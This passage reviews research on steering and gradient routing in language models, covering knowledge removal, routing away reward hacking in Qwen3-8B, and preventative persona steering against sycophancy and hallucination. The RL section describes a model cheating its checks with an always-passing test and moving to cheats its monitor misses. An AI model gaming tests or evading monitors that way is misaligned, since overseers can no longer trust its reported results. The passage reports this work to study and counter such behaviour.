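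This experiment is the closest to steering, but its evidence is a set of sample texts, with no scores for the concept, fluency or side effects. The coordinate also isn't specific to California. Of all the words in the vocabulary, "California" had the scoring vector closest to the coordinate, but "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida" came soon after. Cloud and colleagues welcome this because it shows that a label for one word can capture a broader topic. But for someone who wants to control California without affecting Texas, this is the same kind of overlap that makes ordinary steering imprecise.

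Most other experiments with gradient routing measure how well it removes knowledge. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 feed-forward units in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those units. The loss rose by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general text, so the deletion alone damaged the model's general performance too. They repaired the model by briefly fine-tuning it on general text, then trained it on two of the biology texts to see whether the knowledge would come back. The loss was still 0.182 above its original level on biology and 0.032 above it on general text, which means that the typical probability the model gave the correct next token was about 17% lower on biology and 3% lower on general text.

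In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method by masking the weights' gradients directly, as in the formula above. They also switched the reserved units off during training on some of the other text, so that the model learned to work without them. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved 1 of every 32 attention heads and 64 of every 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. After they deleted these parts, the model performed worse on biology than models of the same general ability trained without the biology articles. Training took about 5% more computing. Restoring the biology by fine-tuning took 350 steps, compared with 50 for a model from which the researchers had removed it after training.

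Shilov and colleagues also tested their method with some of the text unlabelled. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After deletion, the model did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. As with weight sparsity, larger models did better once the training method had changed, but all these models are tiny and the larger ones were also trained on more text.

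*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the range of model sizes to 5 billion parameters, with removable modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. A model with a module deleted performed much like one that had never seen the subject. As models grew, the performance gap between those trained with and without a subject's text widened on that subject and stayed small on others, so removal remained selective.

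### Routing a behaviour in a finished model

Gradient routing can start after pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes adding two sets of new neurons to Qwen3-8B and training them by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its results. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return a program that tested its answer. It could cheat, for instance by returning a test that always passes. An automatic monitor caught that cheat but missed two others.

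Whenever the monitor caught a cheat, only one of the two sets of neurons learned from the answer. By the end of training, the full model used the always-passing test on up to 38% of puzzles, but deleting the set that had learned from caught cheats cut cheating of every kind to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more than the model did before this training. When the researchers penalised detected cheats instead, the model gave up the always-passing test and used an undetected cheat about 26% of the time. Deleting one set of neurons without routing left the model cheating on about 22% of puzzles, so most of the reduction came from the routing.

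This is good evidence that developers can make a behaviour separable in a model of ordinary size, at least if the model is learning that behaviour at the time. However, the method turns the behaviour on or off, and the study doesn't test intermediate settings. Applying it to many concepts would require choosing each one before training, finding text that shows it and reserving weights for it. Cloud and colleagues add that the results are sensitive to all of these choices.

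### Steering during fine-tuning to keep a trait out

Fine-tuning can also teach a model an unwanted trait that happens to appear in the training examples. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues in Anthropic's fellowship programme proposed preventing this by steering the model *towards* the trait while it trains. They add a persona vector, which is a difference in means for a trait such as sycophancy, to the residual stream at one layer throughout fine-tuning, and leave it out when people use the model.

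This works because the vector supplies a shift that the weights would otherwise have to learn. Suppose the model fits the examples best when its state is 3 units further along the vector. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply all 3 units, and the model keeps the trait. If the vector supplies 2 units during training, the weights need to learn only 1, and only that unit remains when the vector is removed.

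Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering over ordinary steering in a September 2025 post, *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, because it preserved the model's score on a general knowledge test. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether it also preserves the model's refusal of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination, at steering strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, this training raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got past the model's refusals on one standard test, with no steering and with the strongest steering.

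| Model | Trait in the examples | Trait score at strength 3 | Harmful requests answered, no steering | Harmful requests answered, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
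| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Here the researchers did measure control of a concept, at 13 strengths, and found that it was only partial. Five of the six models still showed the trait in well over half of the evaluation. General knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within a series of strengths and the text stayed coherent, so the models would have passed the usual checks for damage.

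The hallucination vector changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusal came at strengths up to 1.25, when the hallucination score was still above 96%. The change was an improvement, and Tang and colleagues think the vector was largely undoing harm from the training examples, which had weakened refusal on their own. One possible reason is that inventing an answer and answering a harmful request both mean replying where the model might otherwise decline, so the two could share a direction. If so, the vector supplied that shared part during training and the weights never learned it. Sycophancy steering had smaller and less consistent side effects. In the 14B model, one test showed no change in refusal, a second showed a small improvement, and in a third, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%.

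Each result comes from a single training run, and the strengths may have been too low to suppress the traits fully. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses preventative steering as a baseline, tried strengths of 1 and 5 and found that 5 worked better, though strengths may not be comparable between the two studies. Ward and colleagues also tried preventative steering against cheating in Qwen3-8B, which reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it. The steered model also solved fewer puzzles than the one trained with gradient routing.

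Tang and colleagues' results don't show a clear benefit from size either. Steering suppressed sycophancy less well in the 14B Qwen model than in the 7B one, and hallucination slightly better. Even these differences may come from the choice of layer, because the researchers steered the 14B model at the same relative depth as the 7B model without searching for its best layer.
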